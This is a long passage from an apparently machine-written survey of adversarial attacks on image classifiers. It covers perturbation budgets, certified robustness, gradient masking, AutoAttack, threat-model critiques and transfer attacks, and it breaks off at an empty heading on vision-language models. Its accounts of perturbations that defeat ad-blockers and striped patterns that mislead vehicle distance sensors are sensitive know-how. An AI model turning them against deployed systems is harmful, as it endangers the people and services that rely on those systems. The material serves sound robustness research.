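Nothing in the definition of the test singles out a value of ε. Mądry and colleagues used 8/255 for CIFAR-10 in 2017, and later researchers who wanted to compare their results with earlier ones had to use it too. *Auto-ART* (2026), which presents a tool for automated robustness testing, has it as the default. Scionis and colleagues list the reference budgets now in use, for pixel values from 0 to 1:

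| Images | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.5 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | 40 | 3.0 | 4/255 |

There are practical reasons for a budget of around 8/255. If undefended networks already did well at the chosen budget, there would be little to measure. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average L∞ size of 0.019, or about 5/255, to reach even the hardest target, so 8/255 is a severe test for an ordinary network. It is also far below 0.2, where Carlini and colleagues say noise makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. Many other budgets fall between these limits, and the choice of 8 over 6 or 10 is a convention.

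The budgets for different norms are not equally strict. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 budget. A model's score under one norm is therefore no substitute for its score under another.

### What a certified radius guarantees

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. A certified radius rules this out for one image within a given distance, measured in a stated norm, because no perturbation inside that distance can change the label. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the minimum perturbation, and a certificate gives a lower bound. If the certified radius is 0.45 and an attack succeeds at 0.80, the minimum lies between them.

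Randomized smoothing computes an L2 radius from the labels that a network gives to noisy copies of an image. Interval bound propagation works in L∞. It takes the range of values that each pixel may have within the budget and uses it to compute lower and upper bounds on the value of each unit in the network, layer by layer. If the lower bound on the correct label's score is above the upper bound on every other label's score, no perturbation within the budget can change the network's answer.

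In the four-pixel example, changes of up to 0.05 keep the gap between 0.4 and 1.2, so the label is certain to stay "cat". At 0.1, the size of the smallest successful attack, the lower end of that range reaches zero and the guarantee no longer holds. In a deep network, the intervals usually combine extremes that can't occur together, so the certified radius is smaller than the size of the smallest successful attack.

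Jung and Szyller measured both kinds of certificate on small CIFAR-10 networks. With noise of standard deviation 0.25, smoothing gave ordinary images a mean L2 radius of 0.455. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by about 2/255. A method based on interval bounds gave a mean radius of 0.044, or about 11/255, but its network classified only 36% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 84% for a network of the same design with ordinary adversarial training.

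The guarantee is also limited. Smoothing estimates label frequencies from a finite sample, so its certificates hold only with high probability. Carlini and colleagues point out that a proof about one set of images doesn't cover any other image. A user can compute a certificate for each new image, but it shows only that the label is stable, which doesn't make the label correct.

### How weak attacks make models look strong

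Robust accuracy measured with an attack can be too high but not too low, because the attack can miss perturbations that would fool the model. This often happens because of gradient masking. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, use the term for a defence whose gradients don't point usefully towards the nearest adversarial examples. An attack that follows the gradient doesn't reach these examples, though they still exist. Defensive distillation masked gradients by rounding them to zero.

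Carlini and colleagues recommend checks that expose a faulty attack without anyone knowing the right answer. Most rest on the fact that an attacker with more options can't do worse:

- Many small steps should succeed at least as often as one large step.
- A larger budget should never lower the success rate, and with no budget at all the attack should always succeed.
- An attack that uses the gradient should beat one that only sends queries. If it doesn't, the model is probably masking its gradients.
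- Doubling the number of steps should make no difference once the attack has converged.

The same reasoning applies to targeted attacks. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so if a targeted attack succeeds on more images than an untargeted attack within the same limit, the untargeted search has missed some vulnerable images. Suppose that, on 100 images that don't show dogs, an untargeted attack within 8/255 succeeds on 40 and an attack aimed at "dog" succeeds on 55. The untargeted search has missed at least 15 vulnerable images, and the robust accuracy is at most 45%, not the 60% calculated from the untargeted attack alone.

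This can happen because untargeted attacks usually lower the score of the correct label, while targeted attacks raise the score of another label, so the two searches take different paths. Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to run both kinds and to count an image as vulnerable if any attack succeeds on it.

AutoAttack follows this advice. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) credits its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. It has four parts:

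- an untargeted form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size and uses the cross-entropy loss;
- a targeted form of the same attack, with a loss that divides the gap between two logits by another gap, so that multiplying every logit by a hundred changes nothing;
- a targeted attack called FAB, which looks for the nearest boundary between labels;
- Square Attack, which changes square patches at random, keeps the changes that help and needs no gradient.

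AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. RobustBench, a public leaderboard with more than 120 models, uses AutoAttack for its rankings. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design for a specific defence. Its aim is to show the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model.

### An attack that exceeded its budget

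A dispute over one defence shows why both sides need the stated limit. In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed "ensemble everything everywhere", which feeds a network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from many of its layers. That November, Zhang and three co-authors reported an adaptive attack that cut the defence's robust accuracy to almost zero, supposedly with perturbations within 8/255.

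Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the attack had exceeded the limit. It ran in rounds and kept each round's change within 8/255, but after the first round it measured the change from the previous round's output instead of the original image. When Fort ran the code, the perturbation was about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. The default was 20 rounds, which allowed up to 160/255, or 0.63. At that size an attacker can turn any image solid grey, so even a perfect classifier would fail.

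With the limit enforced, Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. He used a stronger version of the defence than the one originally attacked, so this figure does not directly correct the first result.

The attack's authors accepted the criticism in December 2024, when the senior author, Florian Tramèr, called it "an unfortunate mistake". They then published a corrected attack together with a second group that had tested the defence independently. On 100 test images from each collection and within 8/255, Zhang and colleagues found the following:

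| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbations computed on a simplified copy of the model | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients also averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The attack on CIFAR-10 improved most when it targeted a copy of the defence that took a plain average of the layers' predictions, because the defence's own way of combining them had masked the gradient. So the first attack's reported success was too high, but the defence was still far weaker than AutoAttack's results had suggested. The final figures are based on 100 images and could be off by several points in either direction.

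Zhang and colleagues also tested the original evaluation by retraining the network's last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby. The evaluation's attack found that example only 60% of the time. To avoid repeating their own error, they now save the attacked images to disk and measure the perturbations with a separate program.

### Scores in 2024 and 2026

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data would be enough to solve the CIFAR-10 test at 8/255. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the resulting losses to a formula:

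loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. Better synthetic images lower E, though not to zero. The formula predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with perfect images.

Their best model reached 74% under AutoAttack, three points above the previous record, after training on 300 million images with more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They estimated that human-level performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, nearly a billion times as many. In a small study, they found that human accuracy on the attacked images was also about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer fitted their labels. The predicted plateau is extrapolated from models that score far below it, so it is much less certain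 than the 74%.

The record has barely moved since. Bunzel's survey of RobustBench in July 2026 lists these leaders, measured with AutoAttack:

| Images | Norm and budget | Best robust accuracy | Same model, unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
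| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

All four leaders use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after training. The newest model on the leaderboard also dates from 2024, so the table may lag behind the best research, and for ImageNet it probably does. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports an L∞ robust accuracy of 71.0% under AutoAttack for a network with a billion parameters, trained on about a billion images. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.54% under AutoAttack. These results beat the leaderboard's 62.12% only if they hold at the same norm and budget, L∞ and 4/255.

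### Planting wrong labels to find weak points

Robust accuracy is an average over ordinary test images, so it gives little information about the images that are easiest to attack. Jung and Szyller propose an audit that uses hard cases created on purpose. They call these cases canaries, a term from privacy research for examples planted in training data.

1. Train a reference model and find training images that lie close to a boundary between labels. The linear formula gives an estimate: the score gap minus ε times the L1 norm of its gradient.
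2. Replace the label of each chosen image with the wrong label that the reference model scores highest. Leave the image itself unchanged.
3. Train the model under test on the altered data, using its usual defence.
4. Keep the canaries to which the trained model gives the planted label.
5. Run a targeted attack on each of these, with the original, correct label as the target, and record the perturbation size it needs.

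The table shows results for three forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Canaries make up 1% of the training data, and the budget is 8/255. MART gives extra weight to images that the model misclassifies, and TRADES balances robustness against ordinary accuracy.

| Training method | Robust accuracy | Success of ordinary targeted attacks | Planted labels learned | Learned labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
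| Mądry and colleagues' method | 51.3% | 36.8% | 67.4% | 91.1% |
| MART | 52.7% | 35.5% | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 38.7% | 98.0% | 64.3% |

A perturbation budget of 4/255 was enough to reverse 61% of the learned labels for Mądry and colleagues' method. Jung and Szyller conclude that standard tests miss serious weaknesses.

The gap between 36.8% and 91.1% needs some caution because the two attacks have different tasks. An ordinary attack forces a wrong label onto an image that the model classifies correctly. Reversing a canary should be easier, because it restores the right label, which the rest of the training data supports, on an image chosen for being close to a boundary. The 91.1% figure therefore doesn't estimate how many ordinary images are vulnerable. The differences between training methods are more informative, since their robust accuracies are nearly equal, but they are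 still hard to interpret because the models learned different shares of the planted labels.

Canaries also had much smaller certified radii. With randomized smoothing, the mean L2 radius was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries. With the method based on interval bounds, about 5% of canaries had a radius of zero. None of the attacks reversed a canary's label within its certified radius.

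## The view that small perturbations are the wrong limit to study

A fixed test can rank models without resembling any real attack. But many researchers who run it say they want to protect deployed systems, and using the test for that purpose assumes an attacker who would keep to its limit on perturbation size. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for such an attacker. They surveyed more than fifty papers on defences and found that nearly all used the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random image from the data and may add a perturbation whose norm does not exceed ε. They knew of no applied work that used these rules to secure a real system.

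The criticism applies only to research that claims to improve security. It does not apply to older work on spam and malware, which gave realistic reasons for the limits it set, or to studies that use small perturbations to learn how networks behave.

### Five kinds of limit

Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by the inputs they are free to send. Some attackers must start from a particular input, while others can start from any input. Attackers also differ in what the final input must still look like or do.

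| Limit | What the attacker may send | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no person can detect | No compelling case found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | A banned visitor passes face-recognition cameras in disguise while guards watch |
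| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain content or function | A spammer sends any message that advertises his product |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

In several of these cases a person sees what the attacker sends, but the attacker still doesn't need to keep the change tiny. The audience of the pirated boxing match may see an odd border or a strange crop, but they want to watch the fight and are on the pirate's side. When someone posts intimate pictures of a person to harass them, the viewers are neutral, and the pictures only have to show the victim clearly. The guards are the attacker's opponents, but they have never seen his undisguised face, so it doesn't matter to them how much the disguise changes it.

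For the first row, the group looked for a real product, service or system where the attacker would need an undetectable change, and found none. They accept that a subtler attack may last longer or be easier to deny, but an attacker who prefers a small change can still make a larger one. Even if an attacker did need an undetectable change, a limit on the norm would describe that requirement badly, because norms are poor measures of visibility.

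Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018), in *AdVersarial*, replied with a case they considered a perfect fit for small perturbations. Some ad-blockers use a classifier to find advertisements in the page as the user sees it. An advertising network has to get a particular advertisement past the blocker, and can't keep trying others until one passes. It can download the blocker and study its classifier, so it has white-box access. It also wants users not to notice its changes. Tramèr and colleagues altered advertisements, disclosure logos and ordinary page content, and fooled all seven visual detectors they tested with a 100% success rate.

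This is a real commercial conflict in which the attacker has a fixed starting point and a reason to keep the change small. But the change may not have to be undetectable. Users never see the original advertisement, so a visible pattern might work just as well if it looked like part of the design. In another attack, a Facebook user posts an image that makes the blocker hide someone else's post. He can start from any picture he likes, so his image counts as a non-suspicious input in the table.

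### Knocking over the stop sign

Papers on defences often mention an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues compare this with knocking the sign over, putting a bag over it or covering it with a picture of a different sign. The last also works as a targeted attack, since the attacker chooses which sign the car sees.

None of these methods requires knowledge of machine learning. A computed perturbation has to keep working as light, distance and viewing angle change, and it may not work on the car's classifier. A fallen sign works against every classifier in all conditions. Designers of self-driving cars must already plan for missing and misleading signs, because wind blows signs over, some junctions lack the signs they should have, and pedestrians wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them. A classifier that resists small perturbations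 but classifies unaltered signs less accurately might make the car less safe.

The comparison slightly understates the case for a subtle attack. Human drivers also miss a fallen sign, and someone will report it, so an attacker who wanted only self-driving cars to fail, and to keep failing for weeks, would have a reason to prefer a perturbation. Such an attacker may not exist. Carlini and colleagues list road signs among the threats but add that real attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars.

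Gilmer and colleagues find a similar weakness in other common examples. A driver might perturb his number plate so that a speed camera misreads it, but anyone wrongly fined can challenge the fine, and a person who looks at the photograph will read the true number. A clear spray that overexposes the plate in photographs makes it unreadable to people too. A forger might perturb a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount, but a bank teller who looks at the image will see the smaller one. These small perturbations leave the true content legible, so if a person is likely to check, the attacker needs a change that misleads the person as well.

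### Waiting for an ordinary mistake

The simplest attack in the paper is to submit ordinary, unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test-set attack, and it succeeds against any classifier with an error rate above zero.

A defence that lowers ordinary accuracy makes this attack easier. In Bunzel's survey, the best ordinary model classifies 99.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the leading robust model 93.6%. An attacker who submits random images therefore needs an average of 200 to get a mistake from the ordinary model, but only about 16 from the robust one. Getting a particular wrong label takes more images, on average about 1,800 and 140 respectively if mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong labels.

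The order reverses when the attacker computes a perturbation. Within the usual perturbation budget, the robust model still labels about three-quarters of images correctly, while an ordinary model labels almost none correctly. Which model is better therefore depends on the kind of attack and on whether the attacker can choose the input. The thief with the stolen phone can try one face after another, but the advertising network has to deliver one particular advertisement.

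People with no special training already carry out something close to the test-set attack. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for pictures that had fooled "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a photograph contains a hot dog. Users had fooled it with pictures of a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. They knew nothing about the model's design or training data and made no attempt at subtlety.

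The paper concludes from the test-set attack that, in general, a classifier should be easier to attack if its mistakes fill a larger volume of the input space. Ian Goodfellow, one of the five authors, disagrees in a separate subsection. He considers the volume of errors irrelevant in most cases. For instance, the fast gradient sign method produces one altered image for each original at a given ε. Together these images have zero volume, yet an undefended classifier gets nearly all of them wrong, and an attacker knows exactly how to find them. Goodfellow thinks it matters more how easily an attacker can find an error, whether the attacker can repeat it, and whether other models make the same one.

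In the written version of a 2018 lecture, Goodfellow pointed out that an attacker can search for one successful input and then send it every time. Between two models with the same volume of errors, he would prefer the one whose mistakes are harder to find or worth less to an attacker. He would also prefer a model with some randomness, so that the same input doesn't always produce the same mistake.

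Gilmer and colleagues cite a result in support of their position that also supports his. On an artificial dataset, an attacker could reliably find errors in a network that erred on fewer than one in 100 million random inputs. The test-set attack would need more than 100 million attempts on average to find one. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how a model fares against an attacker who searches for errors, although it does measure the risk from one who just keeps trying inputs at random.

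### How often attackers must turn up

Goodfellow's way of settling the trade-off is to estimate how often the model will face an attack. Suppose attackers send a share p of the inputs. If a model labels a share A of ordinary images correctly, and a share R of attacked ones, its overall accuracy is

(1 − p) × A + p × R

Gilmer and colleagues apply this to a defence called adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to compute similar logits for an image and its perturbed copy. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow tested it on ImageNet with L∞ perturbations of up to 16/255. They used targeted attacks because an untargeted attack may only make the network confuse two similar breeds of dog. The defended network correctly labelled 72% of ordinary images and 27.9% of attacked ones, while an undefended network correctly labelled 0.7% of attacked images.

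The defence pays off, according to Gilmer and colleagues, only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. Together with the other figures, this implies that the undefended network labelled about 74.1% of ordinary images correctly. The overall accuracies would then be:

| Share of inputs from attackers | Undefended network | Adversarial logit pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.1% | 72.0% |
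| 5% | 70.4% | 69.8% |
| 7.1% | 68.9% | 68.9% |
| 10% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| 100% | 0.7% | 27.9% |

The same comparison included a third network, which used a form of adversarial training. It was more accurate on ordinary images than the network with logit pairing, and more accurate under attack than the undefended network. But at every value of p, one of the other two had higher overall accuracy, so the third network was never the best choice.

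The calculation treats all errors as equally serious and assumes that attackers appear equally often whichever model is in use. Goodfellow acknowledged both assumptions and noted that attackers may concentrate on weaker models. The 7.1% also includes only attackers who stay within the perturbation budget, which leaves out those who knock over the sign.

The biggest problem was the 27.9% figure. That same July, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the released version of the defence with up to 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent, where Kannan and colleagues had used at most 10. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the classifier returned the attacker's chosen label for 98.6% of images. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said that their figures came from other models, which they had not released. If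 those models are no better, the defence lowers ordinary accuracy by two points without any benefit, so it would not be worth using whatever the share of attackers.

The same calculation can be repeated with Bunzel's better figures. The leading robust model for CIFAR-10 then matches the best ordinary model's overall accuracy when attackers send about 7.3% of inputs, very close to the 2018 result. For ImageNet, the share is about 16%. Both results assume that an attack within the perturbation budget always fools the ordinary model.

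### Drawing on the background

Gilmer and colleagues also tried to show what a less restricted attacker could do to a leading defence, the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken within its L∞ limit of 0.3. They imagined the network as a filter for prohibited pictures on a social media site. The attacker can alter a picture in any way, as long as it still shows the same thing. For MNIST, this means that a person can still read the digit.

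Their first attack changed only the background. They counted a pixel as part of the digit if it lay within two steps, horizontally or vertically, of a pixel brighter than 0.7, and let the attack change all the others. The network's accuracy fell to 0%. These perturbations are so large in every norm that a budget that included them would also include images of other digits, so a defender couldn't solve the problem by training with a larger ε.

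The second attack drew a straight line across the image at a random angle. It used no gradient and no knowledge of the network or its training data. It needed a median of 6 queries to find an error, as expected if each line had about a one-in-nine chance of success.

Mądry and colleagues' claim covered only changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, so neither attack refutes it. But the attacks show that someone running the imagined filter can take little reassurance from that claim. That person might have other protections, though. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a site could ban a user at the first prohibited upload, and someone who typically needs six attempts would seldom get to make them all.

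This is part of their wider advice to begin with a real system and study what its attackers do. They praise a spam filter whose designers built a classifier to handle misspellings after noticing that spammers misspelled suspicious words. They also recommend looking beyond the classifier. For example, a voice assistant can notify its owner whenever it receives a command, and a phone can measure the depth of a face as well as photograph it. To test the classifier itself, they suggest training it on some kinds of harmless change and testing it on others.

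### A research problem or a threat

In *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019), Catherine Olsson distinguishes a problem that nobody has solved from a danger that someone faces. She says machine-learning experts usually know the difference, but journalists and policymakers often miss it. A network that labels a panda as a gibbon presents an unsolved problem even if nobody gains from the mistake. To call it a threat, a researcher has to say who would cause the mistake, in what system and why.

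Goodfellow defends small perturbations only as a research problem. In his lecture he called the norm limit a "toy game" and compared it to the fruit fly in biology, which is useful because it is simple. Researchers would like to test a classifier on every possible image, but most have no label, and having people label them is slow and expensive. If an image is close enough to a labelled one, researchers can assume it has the same label. Goodfellow limits perturbation size for this reason, not to make the changes hard to see. He therefore wants ε to be as large as possible without changing the true label, because a larger ε covers more images, whereas an attacker who wants to hide would want a small ε.

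Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, argued in 2019 that the toy problem also matters for security. They accept that the norm limit is "highly limited" and that a model that withstands small perturbations may still fail against realistic attackers, but they say a model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against them too.

This argument is persuasive where the realistic attacker can do everything the restricted one can. The pirate who can alter his video in any way that keeps the fight watchable can also change each pixel value by 2/255. The argument is weaker where the realistic attacker lacks the restricted one's control or knowledge. Someone holding a printed photograph up to a camera can't set individual pixel values, and a spammer may not know the filter's weights. The argument also does little to help a defender choose between two models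 that both fail the test, as most defences did in 2018.

Other early responses to the paper mostly agreed with it. *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018) compares the field to a man who looks for his key only under the streetlight. Its author thinks the first attackers to worry about are internet trolls who try all sorts of stupid things to see what happens. A forum post, *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, suggests that the topic may have become so popular because the problem fits into one short equation and requires no knowledge of a particular application.

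### Later judgements

Security researchers have largely accepted the criticism. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) extends it, arguing that harmful inputs to a machine-learning system include much more than adversarial examples. Gilmer moved somewhat closer to the other side. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Gilmer et al. (2019) present vulnerability to small adversarial perturbations and vulnerability to random noise as two forms of one weakness, and expect progress on one to go with progress on the other. If they are right, work on small perturbations is more useful than the 2018 paper suggested, although they still consider errors in noise more practical to measure.

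Nicholas Carlini, who helped make norms the standard measure, has come to accept much of the critique. In his slides *Adversarial attacks that matter* (Carlini, 2021), he asked "Do we have real attacks yet?" and urged researchers to attack real systems with realistic threat models. He suggested content filters, malware detectors and ad-blockers as targets, and noted that the usual norms don't matter for malware.

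In *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, Carlini (2022) regrets that his 2016 paper with Wagner mentioned only attacks with a limited norm. In many situations where security matters, he writes, an attacker can make very large changes or invent an entirely new input. He still defends the small limit because it makes the attacker's task harder, so anyone who succeeds within the limit can also succeed without it. That is a good reason to use the limit when developing attacks, but a defender needs a model that holds up when the attacker's task is easy.

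In a later talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini says that a cat image that a network labels "guacamole" is "not a real threat". He thinks the example is still important because it shows how easily anyone can make these models fail in settings that matter. Attackers of deployed systems mostly use simple tricks that need no gradients. Research on small perturbations has continued, but even this toy version of the problem remains unsolved.

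## When no person sees the image, does size still limit the attacker?

Software processes many images that no person checks first. An attacker on such a system doesn't have to hide a change, so the most common reason to keep a perturbation small disappears. The attacker may still have to limit the perturbation if the image must serve a purpose after it is classified, as a spammer's advertisement must. But if the attacker knows too little about the model to compute a small perturbation that works, a larger one can help.

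### Ad blockers

An ad blocker judges a picture, a frame or a whole page before the user sees it. Users don't inspect the advertisement for tampering, but they are its audience and can leave a site that looks broken. The altered advertisement must therefore still look attractive, and the page must stay readable. Regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission also require that readers can recognise advertising, so a "Sponsored" caption or the AdChoices logo must stay legible.

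Tramèr and colleagues recorded the change with which their white-box attacks defeated each kind of detector. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| What the detector looks for | Change to the image | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AdChoices logo, by matching key points | L2 of at most 1.5 | 100% |
| AdChoices logo, by reading its text | L2 of at most 2.0 | 100% |
| AdChoices logo inside a frame | L∞ of at most 4/255 | 100% |
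| Advertisement in a frame (two networks) | L∞ of at most 2/255 | 100% |
| Advertisement in a screenshot of a BBC page | L∞ of at most 3/255, on the background below the advertisement | 100% |
| Advertisement in a screenshot of a BBC page | L∞ of at most 4/255, one perturbation for all advertisements | 95% |
| Advertisement in a screenshot of any news page | Mask with 99% transparency over the whole page | 100% |

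A mask with 99% transparency can move a pixel value by at most 0.01, or about 2.6 levels out of 255.

The attacks on whole pages had to work without full control of the input, because a publisher can't alter the advertisements and an ad network can't alter the pages around them. Even so, the publisher's mask, optimised once on 200 screenshots of news sites, hid every advertisement in 20 screenshots of other news sites that the attacker had never seen.

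An ad network that has the blocker's code would gain little from larger perturbations, since 2/255 or 4/255 already succeeds nearly every time.

### Image matching and sorting

Some software compares an image with stored copies instead of choosing a label. If the comparison is exact, changing a single value in the image by 1/255 defeats it. Exact comparison also fails without an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues found 41 AdChoices logos on ten large news sites, and exact comparison with 12 stored versions missed 33 of them.

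Average hashing is more tolerant. It shrinks the image to a fixed size and records one bit for each pixel, showing whether that pixel is brighter than average. Two images match if only a few bits differ. By design, small perturbations hardly affect the result, and this method missed only 3 of the 41 logos. But it failed every time the group added up to three rows or columns of transparent pixels to the logo. A reader of the page still sees the same logo. The altered file has different dimensions from the original, so adding a δ to the original can't produce it, and none of the four norms can measure the change.

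Sorting services label images in bulk. The owner of a photo library could object to a damaged picture, but may open it only when a search returns it. How much of the original picture the attacker must preserve depends on his purpose. If he only wants a wrong label in the index, he doesn't need to preserve any of it.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested the commercial labelling service Clarifai. They computed targeted perturbations on public networks, without querying Clarifai during the search. When they used one network, with an average distortion of about 24 levels out of 255, Clarifai returned labels unrelated to the picture for 57% of 100 images. When they used four networks together, with a distortion of about 31 levels, it did so for 76%. These perturbations are much larger than the ones that made AlexNet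 classify images as ostriches in 2013, which had an average distortion of 1.7 levels, but the 2013 attackers had full access to the network.

### Vehicles and robots

A car acts on its camera images within a fraction of a second, so nobody reviews them first. Other people on the road can see the attacker's pattern, but they may take something like a striped panel for decoration. The attacker doesn't have to preserve a message or a picture of a product, so the pattern only has to keep fooling the classifier as the light, distance and viewing angle change.

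Plain black-and-white stripes can be enough, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). Sara Rampazzi's team, working with two universities in Japan, studied systems that estimate distance with two cameras mounted side by side. Such a system finds the same point in both images and measures how far its position shifts between them:

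distance = focal length × gap between the cameras ÷ shift

Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the cameras are 12 centimetres apart. A point that shifts by 12 pixels between the two images is 10 metres away. If the surface has stripes that repeat every 6 pixels, the software may match a stripe in one image with its neighbour in the other. It would then measure a shift of 18 pixels and place the surface at 6.7 metres, or measure 6 pixels and place it at 20 metres.

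In one test, the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The system behind it estimated that part of the vehicle was closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger a response such as braking. A small pattern in the right place could be enough. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. Rampazzi pointed out that the problem can occur without an attacker, because an ordinary fence can have the same effect.

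These systems estimate distances and don't assign labels, so the result doesn't show how large a perturbation must be to fool a classifier. But a small change has no advantage for the attacker here, as with the covered stop sign. Black and white stripes on a mid-grey panel change every value by 0.5, about sixteen times the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. Fainter stripes would only be harder for the cameras to detect.

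### A larger perturbation transfers better

The attacks on ad blockers needed only small perturbations because the attacker had the model. An attacker who has to compute the perturbation on a substitute model may need a larger one. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of MNIST and tested each network on digits perturbed to fool the others. They also repeated the test after enlarging the perturbations from an average distortion of about 0.06 to 0.1 without changing their direction. In the table, networks A and B have different designs but were trained on the same half of the images, and network C was trained on the other half.

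| Perturbations computed for | Tested on | Errors at about 0.06 | Errors at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, first half | Network B, first half | 26.2% | 98% |
| Network A, first half | Network C, second half | 5.9% | 43% |
| Network B, first half | Network A, first half | 6.25% | 96% |
| Network B, first half | Network C, second half | 5.1% | 22% |
| Network C, second half | Network A, first half | 8.2% | 27% |
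| Network C, second half | Network B, first half | 8.2% | 50% |

Enlarging network A's perturbations about 1.6 times, from a distortion of 0.062 to about 0.1, raised the error rate on network C from 5.9% to 43%. Random noise with a distortion of 0.1 caused errors on fewer than 3% of images, so the extra size helped only because the perturbations' direction was already harmful to network C.

In the four-pixel example, the classifier has weights of (3, −1, 2, −2) and a gap of 0.8, and the smallest L∞ perturbation that closes the gap is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1). Suppose the attacker uses this perturbation against a second classifier with the same gap but weights of (2, −1, −0.5, −2). It closes only 0.45 of the 0.8, because the third weight is now negative and raising that pixel widens the gap. Multiplying the perturbation by 1.78 closes the whole gap. On a third classifier with weights of (1,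 2, 1, 0), the pixels' contributions add up to zero, so the perturbation fails at any size.

Stretching a finished perturbation keeps its direction. Raising the confidence margin κ in the Carlini and Wagner attack enlarges the perturbation during the search, so the optimiser can also find a better direction for the larger size. In the 2016 tests with two models, each trained on half of the MNIST data, the share of perturbations that transferred from one to the other rose steadily as κ increased from 0 to close to 100% at κ = 20. Transfer from an ordinary model to one with defensive distillation reached 100% only at κ = 40.

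### Keeping the target label on another model

The errors in the table above count any wrong label. Getting the classifier to output one particular label is harder, and a larger perturbation alone does little to help. Liu and colleagues tried this with five ImageNet networks and 100 photographs, and gave each photograph a target label far from the true one.

| Perturbation | Average distortion (0 to 255) | Result on a network not used in the search |
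|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, from one network | 1.2 to 1.6 | 84% to 100% still correct |
| Untargeted, from one network | about 23 | 5% to 39% still correct |
| Untargeted, from four networks | about 17 | 0% to 6% still correct |
| Targeted, from one network | about 23 | 0% to 4% given the target label |
| Targeted, from one network | about 31 | 0% to 5% given the target label |
| Targeted, from four networks | about 30 | 11% to 46% given the target label |

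For untargeted attacks, success depended mostly on the size of the perturbation. For targeted attacks, raising the distortion from 23 to 31 levels barely helped, but searching on four networks at once worked far better than searching on one at the same size. The attack averages the four networks' softmax values and lowers the loss of that average for the target label. A perturbation that produces the target label on four networks is more likely to produce it on a fifth. On Clarifai, 18% of the images from the four-network search received a label close to the target, compared with 2% of those from a single network. The researchers judged these matches by eye because Clarifai uses its own list of labels.

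Enlarging a perturbation in one direction doesn't steadily make the attack more effective. Liu and colleagues perturbed images along a single gradient computed on one network and tested them on another. As the perturbation grew, the second network's classification of one photograph switched between right and wrong several times.

### Commercial vision-language models

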